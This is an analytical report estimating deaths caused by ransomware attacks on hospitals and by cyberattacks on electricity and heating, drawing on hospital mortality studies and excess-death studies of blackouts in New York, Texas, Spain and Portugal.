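The simplest test, comparing patients admitted during the attack with patients admitted before it, can mislead because an attack changes who is admitted. In the first week, the share of inpatients with a heart attack, stroke or sepsis fell by 1.7 percentage points from 14.8 percent, according to the working paper. If ambulances take the sickest people elsewhere, the attacked hospital's death rate may fall even while its care gets worse. If the hospital cancels routine admissions and takes only emergencies, its death rate may rise even if its care is unchanged.

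To avoid this problem, the main estimate is based on patients who had already been admitted when the hospital discovered the attack. The attack could not have affected the decision to admit them.

They do differ from other patients in another way. Someone who is in hospital on a particular date is more likely to be in the middle of a long stay, and so to be seriously ill, than someone who came in during the previous five weeks and has already gone home. A second comparison, at hospitals without an attack, measures how much of the gap in deaths is due to this. The estimate is

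extra risk = (A1 − A0) − (C1 − C0)

where A1 is the death rate of patients who were in an attacked hospital on the day of discovery, A0 is the rate for patients who had entered in the previous five weeks and left before that day, and C1 and C0 are the same two rates at the comparison hospitals. Suppose that 7.8 percent of the first group and 3.5 percent of the second die at attacked hospitals, against 6 percent and 3 percent at the others. The gap is 4.3 points at the attacked hospitals and 3 points elsewhere, so the attack added 1.3 points.

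The actual model also adjusts for age, sex, race, long-term illnesses, poverty (through eligibility for Medicaid), intensive care, the type of admission and the usual cost of treating the patient's condition. These adjustments barely change the estimate with same-state hospitals, which is 1.18 points with no patient characteristics in the model and 1.27 with all of them. This is reassuring because an estimate that depended on differences in how ill the patients were would probably have changed more.

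The method also assumes that attackers did not strike when a hospital was already in trouble. The team tested this by trying to predict the calendar week of each attack from ten features of the hospital the week before, including its admissions, revenue and death rate. None reliably predicted the timing. Attacked hospitals were larger than others, and their death rate in 2019 was 3.1 percent, compared with 2.7 percent at the matched hospitals. The design removes constant differences in death rate like this one.

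### Extra deaths per 100 patients

The death rate among patients already in hospital rose by 1.27 percentage points compared with same-state hospitals and by 1.40 points compared with later-attacked ones. These are increases of 34 and 38 percent over average death rates of 3.74 and 3.64 percent. An attack caused about one extra death for every 70 to 80 older patients who were in the hospital when it began.

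The estimates have wide uncertainty ranges. The table gives each one in extra deaths per 100 patients, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) calculated from the published standard errors.

| Estimate | Same-state hospitals as comparison | Later-attacked hospitals as comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Published article, all attacks | 1.27 (0.41 to 2.13) | 1.40 (0.52 to 2.28) |
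| Published article, without the two largest attacks | 1.15 (−0.03 to 2.33) | 1.26 (0.14 to 2.38) |
| Working paper, all attacks | 0.77 (−0.05 to 1.59) | 1.23 (0.31 to 2.15) |
| Working paper, 31 most severe attacks | 1.28 (0.24 to 2.32) | 1.87 (0.67 to 3.07) |
| Working paper, death within 30 days | 0.17 (−0.83 to 1.17) | 0.29 (−0.77 to 1.35) |

The study's 34 to 38 percent increase is relative to the average death rate of its whole sample, and most of those patients had gone home before the attack. Patients still in hospital on the day of the attack faced a higher risk anyway. At the matched hospitals, which were not attacked, such patients were 2.8 percentage points more likely to die in hospital than those who had already left. Without an attack, the death rate of patients still in hospital would therefore have been around 6 percent, so an extra 1.3 points is an increase of about a fifth.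 Applying the 34 to 38 percent increase to the death rate of patients in hospital on a given day overestimates deaths. Using the extra deaths per 100 patients avoids this problem.

Whichever percentage is right, the increase is far smaller than the doubling in the risk of death that a family would need to win a civil case using averages alone.

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review by Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), reports that the published article found a larger effect for people in intensive care and those with several long-term illnesses. The working paper found 2.2 to 2.3 extra deaths per 100 Black patients, nearly twice its highest estimate for all patients, and linked this to other research in which Black patients fared worse when hospitals were under strain. Patients admitted during the first week of an attack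 had 0.4 to 0.5 extra deaths per 100, but changes in who was admitted make that result harder to trust.

The working paper estimated a 36 to 55 percent increase in deaths for the most severe attacks, in which the press reported diverted ambulances or delayed care. ThreatDown, a security company's blog, reported that deaths rise "by up to 55%" but did not mention that this was the highest estimate for the 31 worst attacks.

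### How the estimates changed after 2023

In October 2023, Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that deaths in hospital rose by about 20 to 35 percent. The working paper's estimates are almost the same, 21 and 36 percent. The lower one was not statistically significant by the usual standard (P = 0.07), so a cautious reader at the time could have doubted any effect.

Both estimates rose between the working paper and the published article, the lower one by much more, from 0.77 to 1.27 points. The team had also changed the same-state comparison group. The working paper used all general hospitals in the state outside the victim's region, while the published article uses a smaller set of matched hospitals, 873 instead of 1,926 in the 2019 data. The number of patient stays in that analysis fell from 1.7 million to 278,000. Matching should make the comparison fairer, and it brought the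 two estimates closer together. The change also means that the size of the estimated effect depends a good deal on which hospitals are used for comparison.

An earlier version also gave a lower death toll, estimating that ransomware had killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021. The press and security companies still repeat that range. The published article's estimate is 69 to 76, or about one death a month, according to Straw and colleagues. Both totals correspond to the extra risk of death multiplied by the roughly 5,400 patients who were in attacked hospitals when the attacks began. The total rose because the estimated risk rose, not because the team found more victims.

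The range of 69 to 76 deaths reflects only the choice of comparison group, which now makes little difference. Applying the confidence intervals for the risk to the same 5,400 patients gives a range of about 20 to 125 deaths. The total covers only traditional Medicare patients who were in hospital on the day the attack was discovered. It averages about one death for each of the 74 attacks, but most of those attacks affected one hospital or a few, while two affected a combined 33 hospitals.

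### Deaths within 30 days

The working paper also counted deaths up to 30 days after a patient left the hospital, including deaths during the stay. It found no significant increase, and the estimates of 0.17 and 0.29 points were much smaller than those for deaths in hospital.

One possible explanation is that the attacks changed where or when people died but added few deaths over the month. A hospital working on paper may take longer to arrange a hospice bed or a discharge home, so a dying patient spends their last days on a ward. That would raise deaths in hospital without shortening the patient's life. In other cases, the attack may have killed a very ill person who otherwise had two or three weeks to live. The 30-day figure would miss that death, but a court could still hold that the attack caused it by shortening the person's life.

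The other explanation is noise, since deaths from the illness itself make up more of the 30-day count and can hide a small increase. The confidence intervals for the 30-day results run up to 1.17 and 1.35 percentage points, so they include the working paper's estimates for deaths in hospital. The null result doesn't show that the attacks did no lasting harm, but it does make the figure of 1.3 to 1.4 per 100 less certain than its publication in a leading journal might suggest. That figure is best treated as an estimate of deaths before discharge.

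### Neighboring hospitals

The working paper found that emergency visits across the region stayed level during an attack, so nearby hospitals took nearly all of the patients the attacked hospital turned away. Neprash and colleagues estimated that deaths among patients already in other hospitals in the region rose by 0.13 points. The confidence interval, −0.16 to 0.42, rules out an effect as large as the one at the attacked hospitals. For the nearest hospital alone, the interval is about −0.9 to 0.9, which rules out very little. The working paper also found no increase in deaths among patients who entered neighboring hospitals during the first week of an attack.

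*Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined one attack much more closely. In May 2021, ransomware disrupted a San Diego health system for about a month. The paper did not name the system, but Michigan Public (2023) identified it as Scripps from the date and place. At two nearby university emergency departments that were not attacked, the paper compared 6,114 visits before the attack, 7,039 during the attack and recovery, and 6,704 afterward. Ambulance arrivals and waiting times rose, and more patients left without seeing a doctor. Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47, presumably because ambulances brought stroke patients who would otherwise have gone to Scripps.

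The study documents crowding, which is a plausible way for an attack to kill, but it did not measure deaths. The doubling of strokes reflects where patients went, so it isn't evidence that the attack caused any strokes. The study also had no comparison group in another city, so it can't separate the attack's effects from those of anything else that changed that spring, such as the return of patients who had avoided hospitals during the pandemic.

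Pham and colleagues (2024) later studied cardiac arrests at the same neighboring hospitals. Among people whose hearts stopped outside a hospital, survival with good brain function fell from 40 percent before the attack to 4.5 percent during it, as Straw and colleagues report. The count of cardiac arrests of all kinds rose from 21 to 38. These numbers are very small. One survivor among 22 patients would give a rate of 4.5 percent, and the 40 percent could be four out of ten. Nationally, fewer than one in ten people survive a cardiac arrest outside a hospital at all, so the rate before the attack was unusually high, and some of the fall was probably a return to normal. Crowding may still have caused deaths, because a delay of a few minutes can be fatal after a cardiac arrest. The study is some evidence of this danger, but weaker evidence of how large it is.

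Other attacks in California produced the same movement of patients. Abouk and Powell (2024) studied attacks from 2014 to 2020 in *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals*. They identified eight that disrupted 15 hospitals, according to *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware* (Gotkine, 2024). Emergency visits and admissions fell temporarily at the targeted hospitals, while emergency visits rose temporarily at nearby ones. The study did not measure deaths.

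When ransomware disrupts a rural hospital, the next hospital may be too far away to help. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* (2024), by members of the Minnesota team, found that first-week admissions fell by 14.7 percent at rural hospitals and 16.9 percent at urban ones, but that the distance and travel time to the nearest unaffected hospital were four to seven times greater in rural areas. Rural patients therefore face longer delays from a similar disruption, but no study has yet measured how many more of them die.

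### England, Ireland and a trauma center

In May 2017 the WannaCry program, which spread between computers by itself, infected hospitals across England. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared that week with a baseline in the national hospital records. Total activity across all hospitals did not change significantly, but hospitals with infected computers admitted about 6 percent fewer patients a day. The study found no difference in deaths.

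That null result is limited evidence that ransomware attacks on hospitals do not cause deaths. The study counted only deaths in emergency departments, so it left out patients on the wards, where the American study found its effect. The disruption was also much shorter and milder than in many later attacks. With a 6 percent fall in patient numbers, compared with 17 to 24 percent in the United States, one would expect a smaller effect on deaths.

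Another English study linked WannaCry to higher mortality, but it is poor evidence that the attack caused harm. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* examined whether hospitals that shared records with family doctors had better results, and its model included WannaCry as a background factor. Hospitals affected by WannaCry scored 7.3 points higher on a mortality index for 2017 (confidence interval 3.4 to 11.1). If 100 on the index stands for the expected number of deaths, as is usual, those hospitals had about 7 percent more deaths over the year. A week's disruption would have had to add almost four normal weeks' worth of deaths to cause that. A more likely explanation is that hospitals with old, unprotected computers also had other lasting problems, and a before-and-after comparison removes differences of that kind.

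A small American study by Zhao and colleagues compared a trauma hospital's patients in a year with a ransomware attack to its patients in years without one. Straw and colleagues report that it found no difference in patient numbers, injury severity, length of stay or deaths. One hospital has too few deaths for an increase of about one per 100 patients to be detectable, so this finding is compatible with the national result.

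Ransomware disabled most of the Irish health service's computers in May 2021. McCarthy and colleagues (2026) found that the share of hip fracture patients there who developed pressure ulcers in hospital rose from 2.1 percent before the attack to 3.1 percent after it. Pressure ulcers are a sign of poor nursing care and can lead to fatal infections in frail patients. A simple before-and-after comparison can't show that the attack caused the increase, especially since hospitals were still dealing with Covid-19.

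Studies that estimate deaths are a small part of the published research. Straw and colleagues searched five databases up to July 1, 2026, and found 59 case studies from 13 countries that described effects on patients. Forty were qualitative, most of them accounts by hospital staff, and only 14 were purely quantitative. The reviewers did not combine the results into a single estimate because the studies measured different things.

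### Full intensive care units and the CISA analysis

In 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) studied the question indirectly by comparing how full an area's intensive care units were with the number of excess deaths there later. Excess deaths were more likely two, four and six weeks after the share of occupied beds passed a certain level, according to *The pandemic revealed the health risks of hospital ransomware attacks* (2021). A related article that November in the federal government's weekly public health bulletin estimated 12,000 excess deaths nationally in the two weeks after occupancy reached 75 percent, and 80,000 after it passed 100 percent.

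These estimates cover deaths from hospital strain during the pandemic, and ransomware is only one possible source of that strain. Joshua Corman, who worked on the CISA analysis, argued that hospitals can normally absorb a neighbor's patients but had no spare capacity during Covid-19 outbreaks, so a cyberattack would push a region past its limit sooner. CISA's comparison of hospitals in Vermont, where ransomware had disabled the state's main hospital network in October 2020, supported his argument.

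Hospital crowding plausibly causes deaths, but the statistics can't establish that it does. A wave of infections fills intensive care units and also kills people who never reach one, so occupancy and deaths would rise together even if crowding did no harm. The Vermont comparison covers only one attack. The analysis gives reason to expect the same attack to kill more people when hospitals are full, but it doesn't estimate the number of deaths per attack.

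Surveys provide even weaker evidence. In one sponsored by a cybersecurity company, almost a quarter of health care organizations that had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous two years said their death rates had gone up afterward, according to *Hospitals say cyberattacks increase death rates and delay patient care*. The survey recorded what respondents believed.

### Heart-attack deaths after data breaches

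One of the most frequently repeated statistics on cyberattacks and death comes from Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019), which studied heart-attack patients at hospitals that had reported a data breach, not cyberattacks specifically. In the three years after a breach, patients waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram, the heart tracing that doctors use to diagnose a heart attack. Deaths within 30 days rose by up to 0.36 percentage points, or about 36 deaths per 10,000 heart-attack patients. Fortune described these as hospitals hit by "data breaches and ransomware attacks".

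The study covered 3,025 hospitals and 311 breaches, of which only 44 were hacking or other computer incidents, according to Security Magazine. The rest included lost and stolen equipment, staff looking at records without permission and improper disposal. The researchers attributed the deaths to tighter security after a breach, because extra logins and checks slowed the staff down. If they are right, such deaths would continue long after an attack had ended.

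The result is therefore a poor basis for estimating deaths while a hospital's computers are down. The comparison behind it is also a problem, because a hospital that loses patient records may be badly run in other ways, and its care may already have been getting worse.

### Which way the errors run

The Minnesota study covers 278,000 patient stays, but its estimate is uncertain because only about 5,400 of the patients were in attacked hospitals when an attack began, and they were spread over 74 attacks. The two largest attacks, on Universal Health Services and the Hackensack health system, together affected 33 hospitals. Without them, the two estimates are still 1.15 and 1.26 extra deaths per 100 patients, but one of the confidence intervals just includes zero. A small sample can make an estimate too high or too low, but journals and reporters prefer striking results, so the first published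 estimate of an effect is more often too high.

Applying the Medicare figure of 1.3 to 1.4 extra deaths per 100 inpatients to a whole hospital would probably overstate deaths, because younger inpatients are much less likely to die. In the United States, around 2 percent of all inpatients die in hospital. If an attack raises the risk for inpatients of all ages by the same proportion as for Medicare patients, it causes about 0.7 extra deaths per 100 inpatients, half the Medicare figure. Nobody has tested that assumption, and the relative risk might rise more for newborns and women in labor, who depend on continuous monitoring. The total of 69 to 76 deaths is too low because it omits everyone outside traditional Medicare.

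Most of the attacks in the study took place in 2020 and 2021. The comparison hospitals also went through the pandemic, so it should not have created a false effect. But the attacked hospitals had fewer spare staff and beds than in an ordinary year, which may have made the attacks more harmful. The estimate could therefore be too high for attacks when hospitals are less busy.

Some attacks in the database hardly disrupted care, and they pull the average down. The database also misses attacks that never became public. If some of the comparison hospitals had undisclosed attacks, deaths there would rise too, and the difference between the groups would shrink. For an attack that disables a hospital's records, laboratory and scanners for weeks, the working paper's estimates of 1.3 to 1.9 per 100 are probably a better guide than the average, although they rest on only 31 attacks.

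Following patients who were already in hospital prevents errors from changes in admissions, but not from changes in who leaves and when. If an attacked hospital transfers its sickest patients elsewhere, the claims record them as leaving alive and the hospital's count omits any later deaths, which biases the estimate downward. Longer stays bias it upward because more deaths happen before discharge and are counted, which is why the 30-day result is so important.

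Diverted patients are the largest group outside the main estimate. Some die in an ambulance or at home and never appear in a hospital's bills, while those who reach another hospital are counted among its patients. Neprash and colleagues found no clear increase in death rates at neighboring hospitals, which suggests that any extra deaths there were too few to shift the region's death rate noticeably. But a region has many more patients than one hospital, so even a small increase in the rate could mean a meaningful number of deaths. An increase of 0.1 percentage points, well within the confidence interval, would mean one extra death per thousand patients. The risk could be far higher for the time-critical emergencies that ambulances carry.

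None of the studies follows patients long enough to count deaths from postponed care. In studies that Straw and colleagues reviewed, visits to cancer infusion centers initially fell by 63 percent after the attack on the University of Vermont's network, and the number of patients who had waited four months for planned surgery rose by a quarter after an attack in New Zealand. Leaving out any deaths from such delays lowers the estimates by an unknown amount.

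In July, McDill (2026) announced in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* that Neprash is leading a study of rural hospitals and hospitals that mainly serve poor patients. These hospitals have the least money to prepare for an outage, and rural patients have the furthest to travel when one happens.

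## Estimating deaths from attacks on electricity and heating

Criminals attack hospitals often enough that Neprash and colleagues could compare 74 cases. Cyberattacks that cut off electricity or heating are far rarer. The well-documented ones all happened in Ukraine, and most ended within hours. Nobody appears to have reported a death from any of them or published a comparison of deaths before and after. An estimate for a longer attack has to start from blackouts caused by storms, technical faults or other events, and then allow for the differences.

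### What past attacks did to supply

On December 23, 2015, intruders remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian power distributors, cutting off about 225,000 customers, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. A customer is an account, usually a household or a business, so perhaps half a million people lost power. Staff closed the breakers by hand at the substations. Everyone had electricity again within three to six hours, according to *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, an analysis by SANS, a cybersecurity training organization. Neither account mentions the weather or any death, but both teams were investigating the cyberattack and had no particular reason to look at death records.

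A year later, around midnight on December 17, an attack on a substation near Kyiv cut 200 megawatts of supply. That was about a fifth of the capital's nighttime consumption, the head of the national grid company said in remarks carried by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. His staff switched the equipment to manual control, began restoring power after 30 minutes and finished within an hour and a quarter, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016). Again, there is no mention of deaths or the temperature.

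The cybersecurity firm Mandiant attributed an October 2022 cyberattack on a Ukrainian energy facility to Sandworm, a Russian military hacking group, but did not disclose the place, the length of the outage or the number of people affected, according to The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes* (2023). Missiles struck the same city during the outage, and grid operators were also deliberately shutting off power for hours at a time. Mandiant said it could not separate the effects of the cyberattack from those of the missiles and planned shutoffs. Even with complete death records, a researcher could not tell which deaths the cyberattack caused.

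The blackout in Caracas on January 3, 2026, during the American operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, is also hard to use. President Trump credited "a certain expertise", which many people took to mean a cyberattack. But Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes photographs and videos of serious physical damage to at least three substations, and Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm in conflicts, recorded the state power company's statement about two of them. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, says nobody outside the operation knows what the US Cyber Command contributed. In late November 2026, *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities* (2026), an AI-written news summary from Industrial Cyber Brief, relayed a press report of a cyberattack on Israel's grid without confirmation of the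 cause. Neither event should be counted as a cyberattack blackout yet.

The attack on heating in the Ukrainian city of Lviv is the clearest case of a cyberattack that exposed people to cold. At 2 a.m. on January 23, 2024, 324 heating points stopped working in the Sykhiv district, according to UNN's *A residential area in Lviv was left without heating* (2024). Staff had restarted 175 of them by 9:30 that morning. The mayor then announced that heating was back and hot water was at 30 percent, according to Kraevskaya's *Heat supply restored in Lviv's Sykhiv district after suspected hacker attack*, apparently published the same day. By the morning of a later day, every house had heat and 98 percent had hot water, according to UNN's *In Lviv, hot water and heating have been restored*.

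Later accounts of the Lviv attack disagree about how many people lost heat. *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter* (The Record, 2024) gives the Ukrainian security service's figure of "more than 600 households" and puts the district's population at about 100,000. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, wrote that the heating company supplied over 600 apartment buildings and that the repair took almost two days in sub-zero temperatures. If each heating point serves a building, as is usual in such districts, the 324 failed points would have served far more than 600 households. Dragos's figure covers every building the company supplied, including some that may have stayed warm. Most likely, tens of thousands of people lost heat for between a few hours and a day, and some waited longer for hot water. None of these accounts mentions a death, and no one seems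 to have checked the city's mortality for that week.

On December 29, 2025, during low temperatures and snowstorms, attackers tried to destroy computers at a Polish plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. Security software blocked the destructive program, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team. The same campaign damaged control devices at more than 30 wind and solar sites, which kept producing electricity. At a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 residents, the attackers stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Operators recovered quickly and the heat stayed on, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). No consumers lost power or heat, so the case does not show how many people a successful attack would have killed.

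### Deaths after blackouts with other causes

In August 2003 a fault that began in Ohio blacked out much of the northeastern United States, including all of New York City. In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) compared the city's deaths on the two days of the blackout with the number predicted by a model of daily deaths. Accidental deaths were 122 percent higher than predicted, and other deaths were 25 percent higher (confidence interval 12 to 41 percent). This amounted to about 90 excess deaths, far more than the few that officials linked to the blackout at the time.

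*Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, a study of Florida nursing homes, notes in its discussion of the New York result that the risk of death stayed elevated for the rest of the month. If the blackout had only hastened the deaths of people who were about to die, deaths should have fallen below normal in the following weeks.

The Texas blackout of February 2021, during Winter Storm Uri, was longer and colder. Power plants and gas supplies froze, and the grid operator ordered cuts that left millions of homes without electricity for days. The Texas Department of State Health Services eventually counted 246 deaths connected with the storm, using death certificates and reports from medical examiners. BuzzFeed News (2021) instead compared all deaths in the state that week with the number expected from earlier years and the course of the pandemic, and estimated 702 excess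 deaths, with a range of 426 to 978.

The official count misses some deaths, as any case-by-case count does. For example, it misses a person with heart disease who died in a cold apartment and whose death certificate lists only heart disease. The excess estimate includes that person, but it also includes deaths that the storm would have caused even if the power had stayed on.

Comparing nursing homes that lost power with those that kept it helps separate the effect of the outage from that of the weather, because both groups went through the same storm. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* found that 231 of 1,174 Texas nursing homes reported losing power or water, and that this raised their death rate by 0.13 percentage points (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.23). The Florida study found that, after Hurricane Irma in 2017, residents of homes that lost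 power had 24 percent higher odds of dying within a week of landfall and 12 percent higher odds within 30 days. Both results suggest that losing power kills frail people in addition to those killed by the storm itself, although homes that lose power may also be worse prepared in other ways.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

The blackout of April 28, 2025 is the best recent test of how many deaths a power loss alone causes, because the weather was mild and there was no storm. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. for about ten hours. The Spanish grid operator ruled out a cyberattack the next day, and a government report in June gave technical causes, according to *Blackout in Spain*, a study of the emergency medical services. Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal.

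*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez et al., 2025) used Spain's daily mortality monitoring system, which predicts expected deaths from past years. It found 147 more deaths than expected over three days, with a confidence interval from −35 to 330. There was no excess on the day of the blackout, and there were 84 and 83 excess deaths on the next two days. The study also calculated the same three-day figure for 162 days in the same part of the year across six years, and the blackout's excess was the twelfth largest. An excess at least that large would therefore occur by chance about 7 percent of the time.

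In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) built a more detailed model. They trained it on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024 by region, age and sex, adjusted for temperature, holidays and the pandemic, and tested its predictions on the early months of 2025. They estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over the three days, with a 95 percent credible interval of 28 to 300 (under the model, the true number has a 95 percent probability of being in this range). For the whole week, they estimated 72 excess deaths, with an interval of −202 to 319. In Portugal, they found no clear excess in any period.

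Given the newer study, a real effect in Spain is more likely than not, but its size is very uncertain. The two teams disagree about who died. García-García and colleagues found the largest excess among people aged 65 to 84, while Konstantinoudis and Riou found it among women aged 85 and over. The excess faded over a week, which may mean that the blackout brought some deaths forward by only a few days. The 30-day results raise the same problem for hospital attacks. A single death rate is also hard to estimate because Portugal's results differed from Spain's, even though it lost power at the same moment and for a similar time. Better backup power in care homes or chance could explain the difference.

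### How losing power or heat kills

Texas attributed 161 of the 246 deaths to exposure to extreme cold and 25 to existing illnesses that the storm had made worse. In summer the danger is heat, because a blackout stops fans and air conditioning. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* reports that local blackouts in New York in July 1999 and July 2006 each affected about 200,000 residents during heatwaves, when demand for electricity is highest. Accidental blackouts are therefore most likely when they are most dangerous, and an attacker can also choose to strike on such a day.

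Some people die of carbon monoxide poisoning after running a generator or charcoal grill indoors during an outage, and others die in fires started by candles. Carbon monoxide killed 19 people in Texas. Carbon monoxide and fires together caused four of the eight official deaths in Spain and Portugal, where the outage lasted only ten hours. These deaths are prominent in official counts because they are easy to recognize.

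People who depend on medical equipment at home, such as oxygen concentrators and ventilators, are in danger as soon as the batteries run out. Longer outages also interrupt dialysis, as happened in New York after Superstorm Sandy in 2012. In tall buildings, elevators and water pumps stop. Emergency crews performed 800 elevator rescues during the 2003 blackout, according to *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, and were unavailable for other calls during those rescues. Telephone failures can also delay ambulances by preventing patients from calling for help.

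Blackouts also disable traffic lights, but there is little evidence that dark intersections cause many deaths. Texas counted 22 deaths in vehicle crashes, though icy roads alone could explain most of them.

Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that delayed emergency care and disrupted treatment of chronic illness may have caused the roughly 160 deaths in Spain that officials did not confirm. This is plausible, but they had no data on causes of death to test it.

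### Deaths per million people per day

The toll depends mostly on four things: how many people lose power, how long they are without it, how hot or cold it is, and how much backup power hospitals, care homes and patients have. The first two can be combined into person-days, the number of people multiplied by the days each spent without power. A rough death rate is then

r = excess deaths / (people without power × days without power)

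and the expected toll of another blackout is r multiplied by its person-days.

In New York, about eight million people lost power for roughly a day. The confidence interval for non-accidental deaths implies about 50 to 140 deaths in total. In Texas, a University of Houston survey found that 69 percent of residents lost power at some point, for 42 hours on average. For a population of 29 million, that comes to about 35 million person-days. Mainland Spain has about 45 million people and mainland Portugal about 10 million, so ten hours without power comes to about 23 million person-days.

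| Blackout | Deaths | Million person-days | Deaths per million people per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2003, excess | 90 (50 to 140) | 8 | 11 (6 to 17) |
| Texas, 2021, official | 246 | 35 | 7 |
| Texas, 2021, excess | 702 (426 to 978) | 35 | 20 (12 to 28) |
| Spain, 2025, Konstantinoudis and Riou | 167 (28 to 300) | 19 | 9 (1.5 to 16) |
| Spain, 2025, García-García and colleagues | 147 (−35 to 330) | 19 | 8 (−2 to 18) |
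| Portugal, 2025, Konstantinoudis and Riou | 6 (−65 to 73) | 4 | 1 (−15 to 17) |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025, official | 8 | 23 | 0.3 |

The excess-death estimates for New York, Texas and Spain range from 8 to 20 per million people per day. About 25 people per million die on a normal day in Spain, so a day without power would raise the death rate by roughly a third to four-fifths. Reasonable but rough starting points are 10 per million per day for a sudden blackout in moderate weather and 20 for one in severe cold. The data don't rule out a rate close to zero for a short blackout on a mild day, which may have been the case in Portugal.

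The formula also assumes that each hour without power is as deadly as the last, which nobody has tested. Most studies record only whether a place had a blackout on a given day, and Spain has no official record of when each district got its power back. Homes stay warm for some hours after the heating stops, and many hospitals have generator fuel for a few days, so deaths probably come faster once the fuel runs out or the pipes freeze. An hourly average from a ten-hour blackout would then be too low for a ten-day one. It could instead be too high if much of the harm comes when the power first fails, as elevators and phones stop working and patients are stranded.

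Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research finding that smaller outages in New York City between 2002 and 2014 raised deaths by 2 to 6 percent over the next one to three days. These figures are hard to apply to a national blackout, because people in a district without power can use ambulances, hospital beds and warm rooms in neighboring areas, which is not possible when the whole country loses power.

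### From blackouts to cyberattacks

The rates predict between half a death and two and a half deaths for the 2015 attack in Ukraine. That attack left half a million people without power for three to six hours, or about 60,000 to 120,000 person-days. Around 20 people die on an ordinary day in a Ukrainian population of that size, and the number varies by four or five from day to day by chance alone, so no statistical method could have detected the effect. The rates predict less than one death for the 2016 attack, which caused fewer person-days without power. If 100,000 people in Lviv had been without heat for a full day, the cold deaths in Texas would suggest about half a death, and most residents of Sykhiv could probably still use electric heaters. The lack of reported deaths is therefore expected from attacks this short, and it is not evidence that a longer one would be harmless.

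These death rates apply only partly to cyberattacks, mainly because of how long the outages last. In 2015 and 2016 the attackers opened breakers but left the lines and transformers intact, so crews could restore the supply by hand. A storm that brings down lines, or freezes power plants as in Texas, leaves damage to repair. The Texas figures also include deaths caused by the storm itself, so 20 deaths per million per day is too high for an attack in mild weather.

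Other differences could make a cyberattack deadlier. Residents of Harris County, which includes Houston, had received warnings of the cold since February 10, days before the storm arrived, according to *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*. A cyberattack comes without a forecast, so people would not have charged spare oxygen batteries or moved frail relatives beforehand. Attackers can also interfere with the response. In Ukraine in 2015, they flooded the distributors' call centers so that customers could not report the outage, and wiped computers that staff needed for the repair. SANS warned that utilities more dependent on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand as the Ukrainians did. Many American and western European utilities are more automated, so restoring their power may take longer than the few hours it took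 in Ukraine.

### Would damaged equipment make the outage longer?

If an attack destroyed large transformers or generators, manual switching would not restore power. Large transformers are usually made to order, and utilities can wait a year or more for one. The question is whether attackers can cause such damage through computers at enough sites at once.

There is some evidence that cyberattacks can physically damage grid equipment. In a 2007 test, the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by sending commands that opened and closed its breakers at the wrong moments. *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*, a Wired article reposted by the Information Professionals Association, describes a 2019 reassessment of the 2016 Kyiv attack by the cybersecurity firm Dragos, which concluded that the hackers had meant to cause lasting damage and an outage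 of weeks or months. SecurityWeek also reported the reassessment, by the Dragos researcher Joe Slowik. He thought the attackers expected operators to restore power by hand and wanted the equipment's protective devices to be disabled when they did. If so, the quick manual restoration that limited the harm in 2016 could have caused the damage the attackers intended.

In its 2017 report on the same malware, *CRASHOVERRIDE*, Dragos had judged that an attack on several sites at once would cause outages of only hours, or potentially a few days, "not weeks or more". The two positions can be reconciled, since the 2017 report concerns what the malware would probably achieve and the later one what its makers wanted. The 2016 attack caused an outage of little more than an hour.

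Later attacks that did damage or stop equipment also had little effect on consumers. In Poland the attackers ruined control devices at the wind and solar sites, and the grid lost remote control of them but did not lose any electricity. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports that a cyberattack in July 2026 put a small British generator out of action for four days without a noticeable effect on the national supply. Grids keep spare capacity so that they can lose a plant without cutting anyone off. To cause a long blackout, an attacker would have to damage many sites, or a few that have no substitute, in ways that take a long time to repair.

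Repeated missile and drone strikes have destroyed that much equipment in Kyiv. *Emergency Power Outages Lifted in Kyiv* (Ministry of Energy of Ukraine, 2025) reports that up to half of the capital's electricity consumers were without power at the same time in December 2025. In January 2026 the mayor, Vitali Klitschko, called the power and heat situation worse than at any time in the previous four years of war, DW reported. The grid company rationed the remaining power through outages scheduled by the hour, which spread the person-days without power across the city instead of leaving the same people without it for weeks. This kind of rationing works only while operators can still control the switches, and an attack on the control system would also try to take that control from them.

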